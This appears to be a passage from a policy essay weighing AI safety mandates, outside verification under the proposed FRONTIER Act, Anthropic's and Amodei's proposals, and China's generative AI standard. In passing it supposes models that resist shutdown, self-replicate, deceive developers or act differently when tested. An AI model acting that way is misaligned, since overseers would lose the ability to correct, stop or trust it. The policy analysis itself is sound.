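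Russell and eight colleagues developed the proposal in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They thought a good red line would prohibit something measurable that almost everyone finds unacceptable, and would apply in every country. Not all of their nine examples met these criteria. Whether a model has given effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. The group did not recommend putting the list into law as it stood.

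The difficulty of defining weapons advice is serious, because such advice is one of the harms that frontier AI laws are most meant to prevent. Unauthorised copying and hacking are easier to define, though a rule would still have to say whose authorisation counts. Lists of prohibited harms become vaguer as they get longer. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) sets out seven areas in which workshop participants proposed red lines, including loss of control, cyberattack, and "human rights & justice". Nobody could test a model against the last of these without first deciding what it covers.

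A red line is a performance standard, but Russell also proposed one clear feature mandate, which he called a termination obligation. Providers would have to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to stop a system and any copies it had created, and use it when they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. This went further than the shutdown clause in SB 1047, which covered only copies under the developer's control, not one that a model had made of itself on someone else's machine.

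Russell did not think the government could yet prescribe much more. Regulators can require a nuclear plant to follow an accepted design, but he told the senators that nobody understood AI well enough to write an equivalent template.

### Proofs of safety

Passing tests for forbidden behaviour does not show that a model will never behave that way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although evaluators had examined it for months. Its 17 authors, who include Russell, want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety rather than test results.

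The guarantee would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification, in a form outsiders can check, or calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that helps screen and design DNA sequences. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would rule out sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and the system would have to verify that the risk from each sequence stayed below a set limit.

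Any such guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe backup if events stop matching the model's predictions.

With guarantees of this kind, a government could set a performance standard that limits how often accidents of each size may happen per year, and require developers to prove that they meet it. A developer could meet the standard by combining imperfect safeguards. For example, if two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases.

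Other proposals from the same school would require specific safety features. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that if researchers discovered a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might have to require it for every model above a certain capability level. In his testimony, Russell proposed computer chips that would run software only after checking a proof of its safety. At first, the chips might check only for a digital signature from an authorised producer. He admitted that the change would be "a huge lift".

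| Proposal | Kind of rule | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Performance standard | How to prevent the forbidden behaviour |
| Termination obligation | Feature mandate | How the mechanism works |
| Maximum accident rate, backed by proof | Performance standard | The design of the model and its safeguards |
| Safe-by-design method above a capability threshold | Feature mandate | Details within the required method |
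| Chips that check software for a proof | Feature mandate, mainly on chipmakers | How to make software that passes the check |

No developer today could comply with a law requiring proof that a whole frontier model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats guaranteed safety as a set of research programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding one in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency cancelled an £18 million strand that, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, was meant to support a general-purpose workflow for AI with verifiable guarantees.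 It moved the money into tools for mathematically checking software and other systems, and chose cybersecurity as the first application.

Some narrower guarantees may be available sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues think remote kill switches and provably compliant cybersecurity may be feasible even if their larger ambitions fail. These are also the safeguards a legislature could most easily name in a statute.

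### Forcing the missing research

Anthropic and others argue that frontier safety is still a research problem, so the law should not prescribe the answer. Russell largely accepts the premise, but he told the senators that red lines would, among other effects, make developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems. Such a rule is called technology-forcing because it demands more than the industry can yet do, so firms must invent a way to comply. Rules on car emissions are the usual precedent. Russell and his World Economic Forum colleagues made difficulty a condition for red lines because they did not want one that a company could satisfy with a simple filter on the model's output.

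The argument is persuasive as a claim about incentives. AI companies employ many of the people best able to solve these problems, and they spend heavily to fix whatever is delaying a release. A law that requires only a policy lets a company release its model without a good safeguard. If the law blocked the release until the company had one, the company would treat building it as urgently as any other engineering problem.

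A mandate might also correct underinvestment in basic safety research. A company that funds this research bears the whole cost, but its rivals can use what it publishes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect good specifications and verification methods from such research to make later models much cheaper to check, whereas developers must pay for thorough testing again with every new model.

The argument supports performance standards much better than feature mandates, because a legislature cannot order companies to install a device that nobody has invented. It also requires a regulator willing to keep products off the market. If every developer failed the test, the government would have to withdraw all the leading models or back down, and companies that expected it to back down would have less reason to do the research. The test also has to measure the danger itself. Otherwise companies will spend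 money on passing the test instead of reducing the danger, which is a particular worry with models that can often distinguish tests from real use.

### Competition, inspection and certainty

Safeguards cost money, delay launches and sometimes make a product less useful. A developer that adopts one alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so every company may skip a safeguard that it would accept if its rivals had to adopt it too. Russell compares the race between developers to this kind of trap, a prisoner's dilemma, in an interview with Faggella (*Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*). He has also said that most chief executives of leading AI companies admit there is enormous danger and say they wish to slow down or stop, according to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*. If he is right, these executives are already persuaded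 and need a rule that binds their competitors.

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it endorsed SB 53, but that law sets a minimum only for disclosure. A developer under pressure can still weaken a safeguard if it discloses the change. A law requiring the safeguard would prevent the developer from weakening it. However, it would not restrain developers outside the law's reach, and some companies might do no more than the law requires.

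Mandates are also easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable care. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after the harm, with expert witnesses on both sides. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, explains that under present law victims must show that the developer failed to adopt a well-established precaution and that the precaution would have prevented the harm. That is hard in a field with few established precautions. A statute that requires a specific precaution gives victims a better case, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence or as evidence of it.

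An inspector can easily confirm that a required feature exists, but confirming that it works may be much harder. A shutdown switch might pass every drill and still fail when a model resists shutdown.

Specific rules help companies plan. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that such rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they would still start mainly with principles, because specific rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That seems fair for a company with billions of dollars and a large legal department, though less so for a new entrant, so certainty is probably the weakest argument for mandates at the frontier.

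A stronger complaint about requiring only a safety policy and a report is that developers choose their own standard. If two companies subject to SB 53 behave the same way, the state may be able to penalise only the one that promised more, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to promise little. A law requiring specific safety features would hold both to the same standard.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks such requirements would merely put AI companies on the same footing as other powerful industries. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that their products' benefits outweigh the harms. He would begin with child safety, where he sees broad political agreement, and then add national security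 standards, such as a ban on selling systems that can teach terrorists to make biological weapons.

### China's standard for generative AI

China's State Administration for Market Regulation has already set numerical safety thresholds for AI services in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry, which translates the title as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists it as a "recommended" national standard, but in practice it carries more weight than that. It supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that an earlier draft filled in the practical detail of binding regulations from 2023.

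The standard lists 31 risks, and its method for assessing a model's output relies on banks of test questions:

| What the test covers | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% acceptable on each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
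| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

These are performance standards, but the document also mandates specific features. Providers must separate the computers or networks they use for training from those that serve the public. They must let users opt out of having their inputs used for training, and if the opt-out is a menu option, it must be reachable within four clicks. They also may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

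Most of the 31 risks concern content. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting violence or pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The list does not explicitly include loss of human control, or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The standard therefore offers little direct guidance on preventing the disasters that SB 53 covers.

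The standard is more useful as an example of how to write a threshold. A model could pass a refusal test by refusing everything, so the standard also limits how often it may refuse legitimate questions. The bank of legitimate questions must cover China's political system, beliefs and history, which stops a provider from blocking all sensitive subjects. The standard also shows that a rule can be precise without fixing every detail. Its pass marks are fixed, but assessors should update the question banks at least once a month, and a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords at least once a week.

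The right pass mark also depends on the harm. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive content but not for instructions on making a pathogen. Raising the pass mark would not be enough, because a sample of this size can miss rare failures. Even if a model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

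Providers might also train their models to do well on the test. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and a provider that assesses its own service can write the questions. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek also helped to draft the standard, so companies may help to write the government standards that apply to them.

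Officials were able to agree on numbers for the standard, but this doesn't prove that the numbers make services safer. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that China could enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models there.

### When a mandate beats the developer's own choice

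A simple calculation shows what the choice between a mandate and a company's own plan depends on. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real safeguard. Let *q* be the chance that the mandated safeguard works, *r* the chance that the developer's own choice would work, and *s* the chance that the developer carries out its choice in full. If the developer obeys the mandate and drops its own safeguard, the mandate does better when:

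*q > r × s*

Suppose the mandated safeguard is mediocre (*q* = 0.5) and the developer's is much better (*r* = 0.8). If the developer has a 50 percent chance of carrying out its plan, the mandate is better, at 0.5 to 0.4. If the chance is 90 percent, the mandate is worse, at 0.5 to 0.72. The two are equal when the chance (*s*) is 0.625. A legislator can therefore believe that companies know more about safety than officials do and still prefer a mandate, if the companies are unreliable enough.

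The calculation assumes that companies obey the mandate. If there were only an 80 percent chance that they would comply, and noncompliance gave no protection, the mandate's 0.5 would fall to 0.4 and its advantage over the unreliable developer would disappear.

A mandate need not replace anything, however. Most of the safeguards under discussion, such as a shutdown capability or protection against theft, could sit alongside whatever else the developer does. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy" in the release of frontier models. If the two safeguards fail independently, and either is enough to prevent the harm, the chance of protection is:

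*1 − (1 − q) × (1 − r × s)*

| | Unreliable developer (*s* = 0.5) | Reliable developer (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard alone | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Mandated safeguard alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.86 |

An additional safeguard now helps even the reliable developer. Requiring it might take engineers away from better work, but in this example the developer's chance of carrying out its own plan could fall from 0.9 to 0.55 before the mandate did more harm than good. This result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If the same deceptive model could defeat both, the second might add almost nothing, and even a small distraction would make the mandate harmful on balance.

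The case for requiring a safeguard is strongest when the safeguard adds to existing protections, fails for different reasons than they do, and takes little effort away from other safety work. Requiring a particular training method has the weakest case, because it may displace the method a developer would have chosen.

### Answers to the charge of lock-in

Mandated safeguards can become obsolete. In the example above, if changes in technology reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.3, a mandate that replaced the developer's choice would do worse than even the unreliable developer. Schuett and colleagues give as an example of a specific rule a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Leading companies already used the technique in 2023, so the requirement might have looked sensible then.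 But Russell told the Senate that year that methods of this type were highly porous, comparing them to nuclear reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

If a mandate expired after three years unless legislators renewed it, an obsolete requirement would not stay in force through neglect. But useful requirements might lapse too, especially if companies lobbied against renewal or the legislature was busy. Companies would also lose some of the certainty that makes specific rules attractive, since they could not be sure what the law would require of a model still in development.

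An equivalence clause lets a developer replace the named safeguard with another that works at least as well. The security section of the EU's Code of Practice already works much like this. An equivalence clause is probably the best protection against lock-in, because a company with a better idea can use it without waiting for a new law. But somebody has to judge whether the alternative is equivalent, which brings back some of the expert dispute that naming a feature was supposed to avoid. The developer would at least have to make its case before dropping the safeguard, and the regulator could compare the alternative with the named feature.

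Legislators can also restrict mandates to risks that are already well understood. Schuett and colleagues, who favour principles at first, think some requirements could already be rules, and they expect a shift towards rules over time. Protecting model weights from theft is a plausible candidate because it draws on decades of experience in computer security. Nobody has a comparable record of preventing models from deceiving their developers, so that is not a plausible candidate. This restriction makes a bad rule less likely, but it leaves the least understood dangers to performance standards, outside scrutiny or the developer's own judgement.

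## The case for outside testing and approval without prescribed designs

A law can let a developer choose its own safeguards and still have someone else decide whether they are good enough. Supporters of this approach agree that officials cannot yet design a safe frontier model, but they don't think the company selling the model should assess its own work.

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its safety policy, and whether the safeguards in that policy are enough. SB 53 requires neither check. Suppose a developer promises to spend two days testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, and does so. A compliance auditor should pass the developer, but someone evaluating the policy's adequacy might conclude that two days is far too short.

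### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues proposed a staged version of this approach in 2024. At first, governments would mostly require developers to follow broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied these principles, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. Over time, governments would probably turn more of the principles into specific rules. The oversight is essential because "safe and secure" means very little unless knowledgeable people check how developers apply it.

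The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

1. The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change rapidly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules.
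7. Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Anthropic's 2024 letters described a similar mix of immature science, weak incentives and inexperienced officials. The important addition is the claim that regulators can judge practices better than they can write rules. This is plausible because a reviewer considers one model and its test results and can ask for another test, while a rulemaker has to anticipate every model for years ahead. But regulators could be better at judging than at writing rules and still be bad at both, especially if the developer supplies all the evidence. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

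They want the level of detail to vary by safety practice. They apply their framework to nine practices and ask, for each, how specific a requirement should be at most and who should specify it. Two of the nine show how the answers might differ, though the wordings here are only illustrative. For vulnerability reporting, a legislature could already require each developer to publish a contact address and acknowledge reports within five days, since software companies have run such schemes for years. For dangerous-capability testing, it might require only that developers test competently, and let a regulator name the protocol and replace it when newer models make it inadequate. The quality of a rule that names a protocol will depend on the people who maintain the protocol, however precise the rule looks.

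### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The legal research group LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support an earlier draft after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

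The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish a safety policy, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its policy and safeguards are adequate.

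A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them up to date. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes this approach because it does not write a single testing method into the statute. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for the same flexibility.

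An assessment would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

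The developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting the facts. But the bill does not expressly penalise it for rejecting the verifier's corrections. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations made corrections compulsory, a developer could publish a highly critical opinion from the verifier and keep selling the model.

To stop the model, the Secretary of Commerce must separately find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that sees such a risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without warning if there is no time to give it. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A federal court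 can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is a fairly deferential test. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure makes the amount of proof the Secretary needs seem clearer than it is. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so arguably only the risk has to be imminent, and the disaster itself could be years away. A court might well read the definition more narrowly.

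The bill does not require prior approval, which is a serious weakness if a developer publishes its model's weights, because no order can recall downloaded copies. The Secretary could act before publication, since orders can also cover development and internal use, but somebody would have to notice the danger first. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must send would help with that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, says the government would see a great deal under the bill but could act only on large events.

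Officials could update much of the system. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety policies within 180 days of enactment, then review them every year. Over time, these requirements could turn broad duties into specific rules, much as Schuett and colleagues propose. But the Under Secretary may only raise, not lower, the computation, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

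The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A June draft would have displaced state law for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July text has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out developers. The three areas do not obviously cover a requirement to build a specific safety feature. A state might therefore still be able to make developers build a shutdown switch, but not make them disclose whether they can shut a model down. Courts would have to settle that question, and the sponsors may not have intended this result.

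### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Anthropic published a regulatory framework that would let governments block dangerous models (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The company wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its proposal (Quartz, 2026).

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess developers, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to petition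 a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

A developer has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, because officials could issue arbitrary orders. Earlier in 2026 the administration used existing powers to restrict some models, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft showed that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. But the FRONTIER Act also guards against arbitrary orders, through written findings, hearings, time limits and court review. It would also make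 its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft goes much further, since a judge would have to settle disputed questions of biology or model behaviour from scratch while the model stayed in use.

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language displacing state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

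About six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive took a tougher position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the industry now has to slow down enough to build it safely. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

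- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
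- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, which would require an agreed way of measuring them.

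A waiting period is a specific rule that is easy to inspect, but it adds safety only if researchers use the time well. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Stanton reports that Amodei does not want to rely on such voluntary steps, because a single company that refused to take them could endanger everyone.

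| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers judge the safeguards of very large developers. Independent auditors check that large developers follow their policies. | Third parties that certify themselves. | Government agencies, licensed third parties or both, plus evaluators working inside each company. |
| Who sets the evaluators' standards | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. | Nobody in government. | The government, at least through licensing. |
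| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce. | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it. | The government. |
| On what proof | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary finding is enough for up to 45 days. | A detailed case that the model poses a risk, which the court weighs against the harm of blocking it. | An "unacceptable risk to the public", decided through a well-defined administrative process. |
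| Can officials update the rules? | Yes, by regulation, but they can only raise the thresholds for coverage. | No. Congress would have to act. | Not among the five principles. |
| State law displaced | Disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk, with no end date. | Much the same, plus the power of state legislatures and courts to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. | Not among the five principles. |

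The worst feature of Anthropic's draft is that it sets fixed federal rules while displacing state laws. If the federal rules proved too weak, neither the states nor the Commerce Department could strengthen them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered a fourth approach on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out her six principles for legislation and executive action. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier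 AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in the testing. Her call for mandatory standards separates her from Anthropic's draft, but her principles do not specify who could block a model or what proof they would need. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replies for the Cato Institute that any federal framework must displace state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

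None of these proposals is law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees in July. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has had an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

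### Who pays the evaluator

If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose work to a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI made this objection to Anthropic's draft, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Finance had a similar arrangement before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings then collapsed. The pressure could be worse in AI because evaluators have so few possible clients that losing one could mean losing much of their business.

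The main reply is that verifiers are licensed, and under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, so it has a good reason to report problems in writing.

Whether this is enough depends on how often lenient work comes to light. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $10 million a year, and its licence is worth $200 million. On money alone, leniency pays unless it brings more than a 5 percent chance each year of losing the licence:

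*break-even chance of losing the licence = yearly gain from leniency ÷ value of the licence*

If officials discovered lenient work only after a catastrophe that happened once in 200 years, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. If they repeated one assessment in five and caught half of the lenient ones they repeated, the chance of discovery would rise to 10 percent and the expected loss to $20 million. Spot checks therefore make the threat of revocation much more effective. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, but does not say how often.

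Other protections in the bill are weaker than they look. It forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the results, but only for the annual compliance audits. It leaves conflicts of interest among the verifiers who judge adequacy to future regulations. Even with a flat fee, a developer could hire someone more lenient the next year. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would take on work that could bankrupt them, but it removes another reason to be careful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent, which might expose a problem, but only after it had developed.

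Breaking the commercial link would be a more direct solution. Developers could pay into a common fund and the government could assign the evaluators, or the government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar approach in 2025, in a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers would not have to please a client, but they might face political pressure, and the government would have to compete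 with the companies for a small pool of experts. With so few developers, it seems better for the government to assign the evaluators, even if private firms do the work.

### What counts as passing

Anyone who can reject a model needs a standard for doing so. The specific requirements that critics of prescriptive rules kept out of the statute may therefore end up in the evaluator's test.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard the standard is to write. It requires verifiers to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and fears a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. Because there is no record of such disasters to work from, two competent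 verifiers could easily put that chance at one in 200 and one in 50, and so reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The standard also allows more danger from a more valuable model. If the benefits were $1 trillion, a model could pass with almost a 10 percent chance of disaster, which few people would accept from a power station or a vaccine.

Each verifier would have to turn this standard into tests and pass marks, which the Under Secretary would approve as part of the verifier's plan. So the objection is right that specification comes back, though in a form closer to a performance standard than to a feature mandate. Verifiers can revise their tests without a new statute, and officials can compare several verifiers' methods before settling on one. There is still a risk that developers will look for the verifier with the easiest pass mark. The Under Secretary could prevent that by setting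 minimum requirements for assessments, as the bill requires, but someone in government would then need to know what a good test looks like. Someone would also have to turn Amodei's "unacceptable risk to the public" into tests and pass marks.

### The cost of waiting

Outside testing delays models that could help patients and researchers. It also delays their use in defense, and Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger the testing removes. Suppose a 60-day review costs society $50 million a day in lost benefits, or $3 billion in all. If it might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it would have to lower the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. A careful review of a dangerous model might easily do that, but a routine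 review of a slightly improved model probably would not, so a sensible approval process would let minor updates through quickly.

The law also has to say what happens if the evaluator misses its deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to finish on time. If developers instead had to wait for the agency to finish before selling a model, understaffing would delay them and give them a reason to lobby for a larger agency.

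Partial approval could reduce the benefits lost when a model is withheld. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access. For example, the Secretary could keep a model from the general public while letting security teams use it to repair vulnerable software.

Competition from abroad is harder to answer. An American law would make every domestic developer wait for approval, but not Chinese developers. Amodei would combine regulation at home with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and stronger protection for model weights. If those measures kept American developers well ahead, a few months of testing would still leave them in the lead. If the lead were only a few months, each delay would use up much of it, and Congress would have to decide how much testing was worth that loss.

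## Whether enough is known to specify a safety feature

Legislators and evaluators need to know what a working safeguard looks like before they can require one or pass or fail it. Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules in 2024 because it thought people in the field did not know this yet. That claim is too broad to be much use, since engineers understand some safeguards far better than others. It is fairer to ask of each safeguard whether a rule could define it, whether a test could show that it works, and whether it would still work on next year's models.

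| Safeguard | Can a rule define it? | Can a test show that it works? | Would it suit next year's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Yes | Partly. Hired attackers can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain. | Mostly |
| Shutdown capability | Yes, for copies the developer controls | Yes for routine use, much less for a model that resists | The mechanism probably would. The drill might not be enough. |
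| Filters against dangerous requests | Yes, for a named subject | Yes, for known kinds of attack | Only with regular retesting |
| Monitoring of AI agents | The coverage, yes. The quality is harder. | Partly | Doubtful for some methods |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes | Yes, for known ways of altering the content | Probably |
| Training a model to have good aims | No | No | Nobody knows |

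### Protection of model weights

A model's weights are a computer file, and security engineers have long experience protecting files from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. A statute could name the level it requires. Nevo and colleagues thought that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years, so requiring the top level would have been a technology-forcing rule.

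Some controls are simple enough to specify individually. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such a limit works because the weights are so large. If they take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs nearly 12 days to copy them out, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need about three days. The control does not depend on what the model can do or how its developer trained it, so it should not go out of date quickly.

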